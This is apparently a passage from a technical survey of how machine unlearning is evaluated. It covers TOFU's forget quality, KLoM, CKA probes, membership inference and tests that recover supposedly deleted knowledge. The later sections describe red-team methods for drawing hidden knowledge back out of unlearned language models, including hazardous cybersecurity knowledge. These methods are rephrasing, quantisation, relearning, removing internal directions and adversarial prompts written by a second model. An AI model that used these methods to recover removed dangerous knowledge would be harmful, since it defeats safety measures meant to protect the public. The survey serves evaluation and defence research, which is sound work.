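The main audit assumes δ = 0, but the certificates for neural networks have a positive δ, so strictly speaking, even a lower bound above the certified ε would not refute them. The test can be adapted to a positive δ, but the correction grows with the number of answers the auditor could give. With 4,500 photos and 3,000 guesses, that number is about $e^{4935}$, so the test becomes useless even at δ = 0.0000000001. With six batches and a small ε, the correction is negligible.

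The audit also takes a lot of computation. With six batches, the auditor needs 50 practice runs for each of the 20 possible choices, plus 100 runs for the test itself. Each of these 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning took 45 minutes to an hour, even for this small network. An operator can run the audit on a small model to check whether a method or its code is sound, but it is impractical for a large language model.

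## Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one

Testers use attacks and audits to look for traces of the forget set. If they can also retrain the model without that data, they can directly measure how much the unlearned model differs from the retrained one. An operator who already had a retrained model would use it, so researchers make these comparisons on small models to learn whether a method can be trusted on larger ones. Their conclusions depend heavily on what they measure.

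### Distance between weights

The simplest measure is the length of the difference between the two models' weight vectors. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) applied it to a collection of unlearning methods. In one test, each method had to remove 1,000 photos, a fifth of one class, from a network trained on CIFAR-10. Selective synaptic dampening and PGU produced networks at the same normalised distance from the retrained network, 0.0208. PGU's network classified 91.8% of the deleted photos correctly, close to the retrained network's 93.4%. The network from selective synaptic dampening classified none of them correctly, and its accuracy on test photos fell to 82%, compared with 93% after retraining.

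A third method also scored 0.0208 and left the original network's predictions almost unchanged. All three methods probably moved the weights very little compared with the initial distance between the original network and the retrained one, so their scores mostly reflected that distance.

A large distance can be just as uninformative. Suppose a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units computes $3\max(0,x) + 1\max(0,-x)$. Its incoming weights are 1 and −1, and its outgoing weights are 3 and 1. Swapping the two units, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged but changes each of the four weights by 2, so the distance is 4. A network with all four weights at zero is closer to the original, at a distance of 3.46, even though it outputs 0 for every input. Real layers have hundreds of units, and nothing makes two training runs from different random starts put the same feature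 in the same unit.

### Accuracy on the forget set

Comparing the two models' accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't involve comparing their weights. The usual measure is the accuracy gap, the difference between their accuracy on the forget set.

An unlearned model can match the retrained model's accuracy on the deleted data and still remember some of that data. Suppose an operator deletes 100 cat photos and the retrained model gets 92 of them right. The eight it misses are mislabelled or very odd, and a model can only match their labels by memorising them. An unlearned model could also score 92 by keeping those eight memorised labels and failing on eight clear photos instead. The two models would then have the same accuracy but disagree about 16 photos. Accuracy also ignores confidence, since a correct answer counts the same whether the model gives it a probability of 51% or 99.9%.

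### Divergence between outputs

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes confidence into account. If the retrained model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$ and the unlearned model gives it $q_c$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the retrained model's probabilities and the unlearned model's is zero when the two sets are identical. If the retrained model calls a photo 90% cat and 10% dog, and the unlearned model calls it 60% cat and 40% dog, the divergence is 0.23.

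*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) measures this divergence on the forget set and treats zero as a sign that the models are "behaviourally indistinguishable" on that set. The models could still differ on all other inputs, including slightly altered copies of the deleted photos. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines success more broadly, requiring the average distance between the two models' predictions on a general test set to be within some tolerance. But an average over thousands of ordinary photos can be small even if the models disagree completely about a few memorised ones.

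To interpret a divergence of 0.23, the tester also needs to know how much two retrained models differ. If a second retrained model, trained with a different seed, assigns the same photo a 70% probability of being a cat, its divergence from the first is 0.12. About half of the 0.23 could then be ordinary variation between training runs rather than a failure to forget.

### How much retrained models differ

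Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this variation in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*. They fine-tuned three copies of a language model, differing only in their seeds, on data that left out all the facts about certain invented authors. They then asked what the father of one of these authors did for a living. The first copy gave the answer "a professional videographer" a probability of about 30%, the second gave it 6% and the third 0.2%. None had seen the real answer, so all three were guessing. A tester who had retrained only the first copy might have mistaken the third for a failed attempt at unlearning.

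The copies did agree on other guesses. All three gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" a probability of about 15% or more. Five unlearning methods gave it about one in a billion or less, and most of them produced gibberish instead. That difference is far too large to result from the random seed.

Cho and colleagues measure the difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one by adding the KL divergence in both directions, estimated from 100 sampled answers per question. They use the divergence between two retrained models as a baseline, and no unlearning method they tested got down to it. They also tested image generators that had to forget the style of Monet, using an approximation of the same measure. The divergence was 0.27 between two retrained models and 84.4 between the original model and a retrained one. Two popular unlearning methods increased it to 180.9 and 334.7,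 even though a classifier found that at least 99% of their images no longer looked like Monet's. When asked for a Monet, the retrained models consistently produced images in some other recognisable style, while the unlearned ones produced images with no particular style, which reveals what they had been made to forget.

A comparison can also be too strict, because a sensitive enough test can find differences between models that never saw the forget set. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) reports that its tests could distinguish a retrained model from others retrained with a different batch size or half as many steps, even with some tolerance allowed. It suggests testing instead whether the unlearned model is close to the retrained one relative to its distance from the original. This is fairer to approximate methods, but a model could pass and still differ noticeably from every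 retrained one.

### The 2023 NeurIPS challenge

The most ambitious attempt to measure this variation was a public competition for the NeurIPS conference in late 2023, which drew nearly 1,200 teams. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. Competitors started with a network that estimated people's ages from photos of their faces, and had to remove the influence of some users' photos within about a fifth of the time retraining would take.

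1. Retrain 512 models without the deleted photos, using different seeds, and run the entry's unlearning method 512 times.
2. For each deleted photo, record the log-odds of the correct label in all 1,024 models.
3. Look for the rule that best separates the unlearned models' scores from the retrained models' scores. Some rules use one threshold. Others use two and ask whether a score falls between them, because some methods produce a much narrower spread of scores than retraining does.
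4. Convert each rule's error rates into an ε for that photo, and keep the largest.
5. Give the photo points, which halve with every further 0.5 of ε, and average the points over all deleted photos.
6. Multiply the result by the unlearned model's accuracy as a fraction of the retrained model's, once for the retain set and once for the test set.

For example, if δ is 0, a rule that misjudges 10% of the retrained models and 20% of the unlearned ones gives an ε of ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. A photo with that ε gets a sixteenth of the points it would get with an ε below 0.5.

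These values of ε are not audit lower bounds, because the organisers used raw error rates without confidence intervals and chose the best rule on the same models they scored, which tends to make ε too high. The scores are better suited to ranking unlearning methods. When the organisers repeated the scoring with 1,024 models of each kind and fresh original models, the ranking was stable across most versions of the test. The exception was the lower-compute version used in the competition, which started every unlearning run from the same original model and had underrated one of the best entries.

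Several entries beat established methods such as SCRUB. The entry with the best forgetting score pruned 99% of the network's weights, so it also lost the most points for accuracy. Methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores, which is evidence against using the accuracy gap to measure forgetting. The organisers point out that the competitors had tuned their methods to this score, while the older methods had other aims. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, only some of the entries still beat the established methods. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested 23 methods in six situations, such as forgetting part of a class, a whole class or poisoned data, and found that even competition winners did not work consistently.

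### Divergence of margins

Georgiev and colleagues also compare distributions one photo at a time, but without an attack. They use the *margin*, which is how far a network's score for the correct class exceeds its scores for the others. For each photo, they record the margin in 100 retrained and 100 unlearned networks and calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions, which they call KLoM. If both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, KLoM is half the square of the gap between their centres, measured in standard deviations. Gaps of one and two standard deviations therefore give KLoM values of 0.5 and 2.

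"Attribute-to-Delete: Machine Unlearning via Datamodel Matching" uses KLoM, which compares the margins of unlearned and retrained networks. It calculates KLoM for deleted, retained and unseen photos, so damage to the retained photos also counts, and reports the 95th percentile as well as the average. A network that answers at random would pass U-LiRA but fail on KLoM, because its margins are very different from those of a retrained network.

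Many earlier methods did worse on this measure than leaving the network unchanged. SCRUB often overshot the target margin. Georgiev and colleagues proposed giving each photo its own target by predicting what a retrained network would output for it, then fine-tuning the network to match. Fine-tuning on the real outputs of retrained networks came close to retraining with less than 5% of the computation, and predicted outputs worked nearly as well. However, those figures exclude the 1,000 to 40,000 extra training runs needed to learn to make the predictions.

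KLoM can miss rare failures. Suppose 99% of unlearned networks match retraining perfectly, but the other 1% give a deleted photo's memorised label with a confidence that no retrained network would show. The divergence is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, which looks excellent, and a test on 100 networks might not include any of the bad ones. An (ε, δ) certificate with a tiny δ rules out such a method.

### TOFU's forget quality

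Retraining a large language model hundreds of times is impractical. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made comparison with a retrained model practical by teaching a model invented facts during fine-tuning, so that retraining only means repeating the fine-tuning. Their benchmark has 20 questions about each of 200 fictitious authors, and the model has to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions).

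For each of these questions, they calculate a *truth ratio*,

$$R = \frac{\text{average over wrong answers } \hat a \text{ of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer to question $q$, and the exponents correct for the length of each answer. A low ratio means that the model favours the truth. The unlearned model and one retrained model each give a list of ratios. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the value at which the shares of the two lists below it differ most. If 60% of one list and 35% of the other are below 0.8, for instance, the gap there is 0.25. The largest such gap is called $D$, and the test converts it to a p-value, which the benchmark reports as *forget quality*.

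None of the four methods in the original experiments reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the set of 40 questions. Some did on larger sets, but only after the models had become unusable. As a check, Maini and colleagues compared several models with one another, none of which had ever seen the forgotten authors, and got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99.

### What a high p-value means

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both lists came from the same distribution. A low p-value is evidence that the models differ, but a high one, like a failed attack, shows only that the test found no difference. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) and *GUARD* (2025) nevertheless state that a higher p-value "supports the null hypothesis" that the distributions are the same. Maini and colleagues encourage this reading by describing forget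 quality as a measure of confidence that the distributions are the same.

With $n$ questions per model, the test rejects at the 5% level when

$$D > 1.36\sqrt{2/n}.$$

The test detects a difference at the 5% level only when the gap reaches about 0.30 with 40 questions, or about 0.10 with 400. If an unlearned model still remembers 10 of the 40 facts and otherwise behaves exactly like the retrained one, the gap is at most 0.25. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates the p-value as $2e^{-nD^2}$, where $n$ is the number of questions and $D$ is the gap. The p-value here is therefore at least about 0.16, and the model passes even though it remembers a quarter of the facts.

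The number of questions can affect the forget quality score more than how well the model has forgotten. With the same gap of 0.2, the score is about 0.40 for 40 questions and 0.0000002 for 400. Scores from forget sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and a small forget set makes the test easier to pass.

The test also assumes independent observations, but the 40 questions concern only two authors. It doesn't match the lists question by question, so a model could know different facts from the retrained one and still produce the same distribution. Maini and colleagues warn that a model that outputs gibberish can score well too, because it gives right and wrong answers similar probabilities, so they report forget quality alongside a measure of general usefulness.

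An improvement in forget quality can also be misleading. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove two authors from a model, which raised the base-10 logarithm of its forget quality from −20.73 to −5.03. The model still recited answers about those authors word for word. A p-value of $10^{-5}$ is a clear rejection, so the test did not pass this model, but anyone who read the rise as progress would have been wrong. The cause was the choice of reference answer. The test used paraphrases, which had become less likely, while the original wording remained very likely. With the original answers, the reported logarithm fell to −31.05. (That exact figure is puzzling, since two lists of 40 can't give a value below about −22.7.)

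An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the gap between the unlearned and retrained models is unacceptably large. The tester first decides how large a gap would be acceptable, preferably by measuring the gaps between retrained models. The unlearned model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies below that limit. Even if the observed gap is zero, a conservative calculation puts the upper end of a 95% interval at about 0.47 for two lists of 40 and about 0.15 for two lists of 400. Showing that the gap is below 0.10 would take nearly 900 questions per model in the best case. With too little data, an unlearned model therefore fails an equivalence test, though it would pass TOFU's test.

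### Same answers, different representations

Two models that give the same answers can still process their inputs differently. In a network, each layer before the last turns a photo into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and the last layer turns the final representation into a score for each class. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared these representations in unlearned and retrained networks.

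They removed the whole class of aeroplanes, 5,000 photos, from a network trained on CIFAR-10, using seven unlearning methods. For reference, they retrained ten networks without aeroplanes, and one more as a control. Their main measure is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). If each row of the matrix $X$ is one network's representation of a photo, and $Y$ holds the other network's representations of the same photos, then

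$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^{\top},\, YY^{\top}\rangle}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert}.$$

The matrix $XX^{\top}$ records how similar the network's representations of each pair of photos are. Reordering the units doesn't change this matrix, so CKA avoids the problem that makes distances between weights unreliable. A CKA of 1 means that both networks have the same pattern of similarities.

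They also froze each network and trained a new last layer on all ten classes, aeroplanes included. If this *linear probe* can recognise aeroplanes, the frozen layers still separate them from the other classes. The table shows the results for the original network, the control and four of the methods.

| Network | Accuracy on aeroplanes | Accuracy on retained photos | CKA with retrained networks, aeroplanes | Probe accuracy on aeroplanes |
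|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.627 | 83.4% |

All four unlearning methods resembled retraining in accuracy, but their CKA scores against retrained networks were well below the range of 0.777 to 0.836 found between pairs of retrained networks. SCRUB and Amnesiac ended up further from the retrained networks than the original network had been. The control stayed within the range, so the test probably does not reject everything.

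CKA and the probe rank the methods differently. SCRUB almost matches retraining on the probe but is far from it on CKA, while POUR-P has the highest CKA of the four methods and the worst probe result. CKA also depends on the layer. In the first three of the four layers that Yong and colleagues examined, even the original network had a CKA of around 0.9 with the retrained one. A probe on a network trained without labelled aeroplanes still recognised 45% of them, so a probe result means little without a retrained network for comparison.

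The networks in this experiment matched in accuracy but did not give exactly the same answers. Their membership inference scores were 26.3% for the retrained network, 40.2% for SCRUB and 4.9% for selective synaptic dampening. A closer look at the outputs alone would have revealed some of the mismatch.

Yong and colleagues do prove that identical outputs can hide different representations. The last layer multiplies a representation $h$ by a matrix $W$. When $h$ has more entries than there are classes, some nonzero vector $z$ satisfies $Wz = 0$. Adding $z$ to the representation of every deleted photo gives

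$$W(h+z) = Wh + Wz = Wh,$$

so every answer stays the same. But anyone who can see the representations can now pick out the deleted photos.

### Does a hidden residue matter?

There is a good argument that internal differences from a retrained model don't matter if people can only query the unlearned model. An outsider sees only the outputs, and if these had the same distribution as a retrained model's on every possible input, no attack based on them could do better than it would against the retrained model. A different representation doesn't necessarily hold information about the deleted data either, since an unlearning method could scramble the layers without leaving anything useful behind. Yong and colleagues accept that output tests may be enough in such cases.

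The argument fails once somebody has the weights, because they can read the representations, attach a probe or train the model further. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned networks on just five aeroplane photos and measured how many epochs they needed to recognise at least 90% of unseen aeroplanes. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached that level, after 44 to 48 epochs. Something in the networks unlearned by selective synaptic dampening made aeroplanes easier to relearn. They reached 90% after 25 to 35 epochs in all three runs, and kept much more of their accuracy on other classes (79–83%, compared with 36–58% for the retrained networks).

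CKA did not predict this well. Amnesiac had by far the least similar representations, and its networks never relearned aeroplanes in the time allowed. SCRUB's networks relearned them in four or five epochs, but lost all their accuracy on the other classes. The experiment shows that a residue can have practical consequences, but it doesn't show how often, because it had only three runs per method and removed only whole classes of images.

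Even for a model behind an interface, the claim that no output reveals the deleted data covers every possible input, and testers try only some of them. As a practical compromise, *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes choosing functions of the model that an attacker might use and comparing their values in unlearned and retrained models. For a model that can only be queried, those functions would be outputs, including outputs for altered copies of the deleted photos. For a model that anyone can download, they should include the internal representations and the results of further training, which has also restored supposedly removed knowledge in language models.

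## Testing language models when retraining is out of reach

Retraining a large language model without a few thousand documents would take about as much computation as the original training, so nobody does this just to check an unlearning method. The tester therefore has no retrained model to compare with, and often no full list of the training data either.

### What goes missing with the retrained model

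Testers can use a retrained model's score as the target for unlearning methods. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, where retraining is practical. It gave each model a forgetting score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for less knowledge of the deleted authors. GradDiff, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, scored 0.97, the highest of the eight. That would have looked like the best result without the retrained model, which scored 0.31. GradDiff had gone far past this target, and its behaviour on the deleted questions was so unlike the retrained model's that its privacy score was 0.003, compared with 1.00 for retraining.

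The retrained model also provides a baseline for correct guesses. If an unlearned model answers 30% of the questions about a deleted topic correctly, the tester needs to know whether a model never trained on the data would answer 5% or 30% correctly.

Tuning also suffers when retraining is out of reach. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials but did not use privacy scores to choose among them, because in practice an operator would have neither a retrained model nor suitable unseen examples from the same source.

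### Invented facts, quizzes and recitation

One substitute is a small test bed of planted facts, like TOFU. This provides a proper reference model, but the problem is artificial. A model may store a fact learned from one short set of questions differently from one that appeared on hundreds of web pages during pretraining.

Testers can also question the model about the deleted topic or check whether it still recites the deleted text. MUSE, a benchmark for data removal, includes both tests, along with membership inference. The tester fine-tunes a model on news articles or the Harry Potter books, then makes it unlearn some of them. The books are a borderline case of data removal because, as Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) point out in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, the passages belong to a single fictional universe and so form something close to a concept.

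WMDP is a benchmark for concept removal that uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Testers use it on ordinary published models with no planted facts. A method does well if accuracy falls to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, while accuracy on other subjects stays about the same. But a model trained without any hazardous documents might well score above 25%, since general knowledge rules out some wrong options. Nobody can build that model to measure its score, so testers use 25% as a convenient target.

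Recitation is easier to define. *Exact memorisation* is the share of tokens in a passage that the model predicts correctly when it has all the earlier ones. *Extraction strength* is

$$1 - \frac{k}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the passage and $k$ is the number the tester must supply before the model completes the rest without a mistake. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token sentence, its extraction strength is 0.75. These measures suit copyright complaints, where reproducing the text is itself the harm. They are less use for dangerous knowledge, which a model can explain in its own words.

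### Membership inference on pretraining data

Membership inference works fairly well in a test bed, where the model has made several passes over a few thousand short examples. In pretraining, a model may train on a given article only once or twice among billions of others, so the article has little effect on it. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tried a range of attacks on pretrained language models and found that most did barely better than guessing. They attributed this both to the size of the training data and to the overlap between members and non-members, since an article that was never in the training data may share whole paragraphs with others that were.

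Some earlier papers had reported much better results because of a flaw that could also affect tests of unlearning. To measure an attack, a tester needs examples that were not in the training data. Outsiders rarely know which documents the developer left out, so they often use documents published after training ended. If the members are news articles from 2022 and the non-members are from 2024, a program that looks for mentions of events in 2024 could separate the two groups almost perfectly without ever querying the model. Duan and colleagues traced several apparent successes to such date differences. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed the same year that simple classifiers with no access to the model beat published attacks on a series of standard test sets. Differences in style or formatting cause the same problem.

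This can make unlearning tests misleading in either direction. If the attack picks up dates, its success may hardly change even after a perfect removal, so the unlearning method will seem to have failed. If the attack picks up nothing, the method will seem to have worked. MUSE's privacy score corrects for this by subtracting the attack's AUC on a retrained model from its AUC on the unlearned one, then dividing by the retrained model's AUC. This is sensible, but it requires a retrained model, which is unavailable here.

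The strongest evidence that pretraining leaves a detectable trace came in 2025, when Jamie Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA, the per-example attack behind U-LiRA, on language models with up to a billion weights. They trained the reference models from scratch on random samples of one web dataset, so members and non-members did not differ in date or style. The attack beat chance, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. An outsider could not repeat this on a commercial model, because the attack requires many training runs on similar data. RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, a news item from November 2026, reports a talk by Ivan Habernal, a professor who works on privacy in language models. He similarly concluded that membership inference can provide evidence that a book was in the training data, but not definitive proof, especially when researchers know little about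 the model.

### Looking for residual knowledge

*Residual knowledge* is information that a model still holds after unlearning, although ordinary questions no longer bring it out. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, distinguishes models that merely stop expressing something, models whose internal representation of it is weaker, and models equivalent to retrained ones. It concludes that no method it reviewed produces a model of the third kind. Testers look for residual knowledge in four main ways.

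The simplest test is to rephrase the question. Dorna and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland in which paraphrasing alone could raise an unlearned model's score tenfold.

Another is to store the weights at lower numerical precision, which operators often do anyway to save memory. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and the low-precision format can only store multiples of 0.1, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported that models unlearned with some protection for their general abilities kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4-bit precision. But when Dorna and colleagues later reduced several hundred unlearned TOFU models to 4 bits, they found no general jump in how closely the models' answers matched the deleted ones. The effect probably depends on how far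 the unlearning method moved the weights.

Testers can also train the model a little further, on some of the deleted data or on related text, and see how quickly the knowledge returns. If the model relearns it much faster than it would learn a new fact, some of the knowledge was probably never removed.

The last approach is to look inside the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives figures from the study. Some models scored close to 25% when they had to pick a letter from A to D. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the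 full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked as most probable on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

The study also suggests how the hiding works. In the models that looked most successful on the letter test, cybersecurity text seems to set off a disturbance that scrambles the later computation. With gradient ascent and three related methods, the right answer seems to form partway through the network and then get pushed down near the output. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the model's internal signal raised the share of questions with the right answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%. This is unusually good evidence of hiding, because one direction, the same for every question, can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the answers must have been elsewhere in the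 model.

### A high forget quality and a high recovery rate

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026), from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, directly compares a standard score with an attempt at recovery. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on all 200 TOFU authors, then used four methods to make it unlearn two of them, covering 40 questions. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO train the model to avoid the deleted answers, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternatives. RMU disrupts the model's internal representations of the deleted text.

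A second language model then wrote and revised prompts in eight styles to draw out the deleted answers. A third model, trained on TOFU as a judge, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed. A score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
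| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a post from November, describes the result as a gap between making information look forgotten and making it resistant to recovery. Part of the gap is unsurprising, since forget quality is a p-value, and with 40 questions the test can pass a model that remembers many of the facts. But the two columns differ in what they measure as well as in the prompts used. Forget quality compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, while the recovery rate is based on grading what the model writes. Even the most direct of the eight prompting styles, which adds little to the original question, had a recovery rate between 77.5% and 82.5%. So strategic prompting may explain less of the gap than the change of measure does.

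The judge is a weak point. Its scores correlated closely with simple word overlap (0.924 over 1,280 responses), but a person who checked ten responses agreed with only seven of its decisions. In one case, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored this 0.739 even though the true answer was a florist and a game developer. In another, the model revealed the true answer, but the judge scored the response 0.190, just below the cutoff. Gupta and colleagues picked the ten responses to cover a range of cases, so they can't be used to correct the percentages in the table.

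The 40 questions produced far fewer leaks when the researchers simply translated them into seven other languages. Only 2.95% of the answers counted as leaks, with 10% in German and none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. But the low rate is weak evidence of forgetting, because answers were scored by word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference was in English, a correct reply in Japanese would score close to zero.

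### Retained, inferred or relearned

The main objection to all these recovery tests is that a correct answer need not come from the deleted data. Gupta and colleagues illustrate their findings with an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The model unlearned with SimNPO, which had a forget quality of 0.999, correctly answered that he was born in Kuwait City. A model never trained on data about him might easily give the same answer based on his name. It would also have a good chance of guessing that he is male, which was another recovered answer.

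Other answers are much harder to attribute to guessing. AltPO's model stated that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt, and NPO's reproduced almost exactly a sentence of some thirty words about another author's parents. The models clearly retained some of the deleted facts, but the study doesn't show what share, because it gives no recovery rate for a model never trained on the two authors.

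How much of the deleted data's effect NPO removed depends on that missing number. If such a model scored 10% under the same prompts and the same lenient judge, the deleted data would account for 77.5 of the 87.5 percentage points, and NPO, which lowered the rate by 14.7 points, would have removed about a fifth of the data's effect. If the model scored 60%, NPO would have removed more than half. This control would be easy to run on TOFU, since it only requires fine-tuning the model without the two authors and repeating the attack.

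Further training raises the same objection in another form. If the tester fine-tunes an unlearned model on the deleted facts and it then answers correctly, it may simply have learned them again. The answer is again to give a model that never saw the data exactly the same training. Dorna and colleagues do this by comparing how much a score $m$ rises in each:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{ret}}^{\text{after}} - m_{\text{ret}}^{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{unl}}^{\text{after}} - m_{\text{unl}}^{\text{before}}},\; 1\right),$$

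where "ret" is the retrained model and "unl" the unlearned one. If the retrained model gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.5, then $R$ is 0.4, and most of the unlearned model's gain can't be ordinary learning.

When no retrained model exists for comparison, a careful choice of test facts can partly make up for it. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed fine-tuning an unlearned model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then testing it on similar facts that nobody could infer from the first group. In their experiments, accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. For a model that originally scored 80%, that would mean about 70%, far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The fine-tuning can't have taught the model facts it didn't include, so those facts were most likely still in the weights. This argument depends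 on the two groups of facts being independent.

The objection is decisive for data removal, because a model retrained without the data could also guess or infer some answers, which is acceptable. It matters less for concept removal, because a model that can explain how to make a weapon is about equally dangerous whether it retained that information or derived it from permitted chemistry. Relearning tests for concept removal still need the control, because an attacker who must train the model on a full set of instructions before it can give them has gained nothing from the model.

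### Testing the tests

Dozens of scores now exist for unlearning in language models, and they often disagree. *OpenUnlearning* therefore includes a way to grade the scores themselves, using models whose training history is known. Dorna and colleagues used a Llama model with a billion weights and the TOFU task of forgetting 20 authors.

They first checked *faithfulness*, which is how well a score separates models that have the knowledge from models that don't. They trained 30 models on the facts about the 20 authors, in forms such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and 30 on similar material without those facts. They measured each score's faithfulness by its AUC for distinguishing the two groups.

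Then they checked *robustness*, using unlearned models. If a score indicates that the knowledge is gone, it should still do so after the tester reduces the weights to 4 bits, and it should not rise faster under further training than it does in a retrained model. The second condition is the $R$ above. They excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness, and any that had not forgotten according to the score being tested.

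Extraction strength performed best overall. The truth ratio, which TOFU's forget quality is built on, was the most faithful of the 12 scores, at 0.95, but got only 0.43 on the further-training check. Membership inference scores were also faithful, at up to 0.93, but did badly on both robustness checks. Dorna and colleagues advise against relying on membership inference alone.

It is easy to read too much into high faithfulness, because the 60 models in that check either learned the facts or never saw them, and none had unlearned them. A score can separate those two groups perfectly and still be wrong about a model that retains the facts but has learned not to state them, just as an ordinary membership attack can fail on models that have unlearned a photo. Only the robustness check uses unlearned models, and nobody knows for certain what those models still contain.

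The grades also may not transfer to other kinds of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) graded 13 scores for models that handle both images and text. The most reliable overall was BLEU, an old measure of word overlap from machine translation. A statistical test like the one behind TOFU's forget quality was again the most faithful but less robust.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

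*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, May 2026) proposed a score based on the model's internal representations. It uses three models: the original, a retrained one and the unlearned one. The method transplants a representation from one model into another and checks whether the receiving model still gives the answer. For each deleted fact, the procedure is as follows.

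1. Run the original model on the question and the right answer, and record the log-probability of the key words, such as a name or a place.
2. Run the retrained model on the same text. At one layer, overwrite the original model's representations of those words with the retrained model's, let the original model finish, and record how far the log-probability falls. Repeat this for every layer $l$ to get the falls $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$.
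3. Keep only the layers where the fall is greater than 0.05, since these are the ones that hold something the retrained model lacks.
4. Repeat the transplant at those layers with the unlearned model, to get $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$.
5. Average the ratios of the two falls, giving more weight to layers where the retrained model made more difference:

$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l \cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l / \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l,\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l}.$$

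"Clip" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Suppose two layers matter, and the retrained model's representations lower the log-probability by 2 at the first and 1 at the second. If the unlearned model's representations lower it by 0.5 and 1, the ratios are 0.25 and 1, and the score is (2 × 0.25 + 1 × 1) / 3 = 0.5. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model is as uninformative as the retrained one.

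As a check, Lee and colleagues scored models that had never seen some of the 20 authors. For the smallest of three sizes of Llama, a model trained without a tenth of the deleted facts scored 0.153, and one trained without half of them scored 0.496. The larger models scored slightly lower.

They then used 150 unlearned models to grade 20 scores on faithfulness and robustness. They changed the robustness formulas to penalise changes in both directions, because the original ones penalise a score only when it shows knowledge returning. Lower precision can also make a model write worse, which reduces word overlap for reasons unrelated to forgetting, and the original formula treats that drop as perfect stability. The table compares the two sets of grades.

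| Score | Faithfulness (Dorna and colleagues) | Robustness (Dorna and colleagues) | Faithfulness (Lee and colleagues) | Robustness (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
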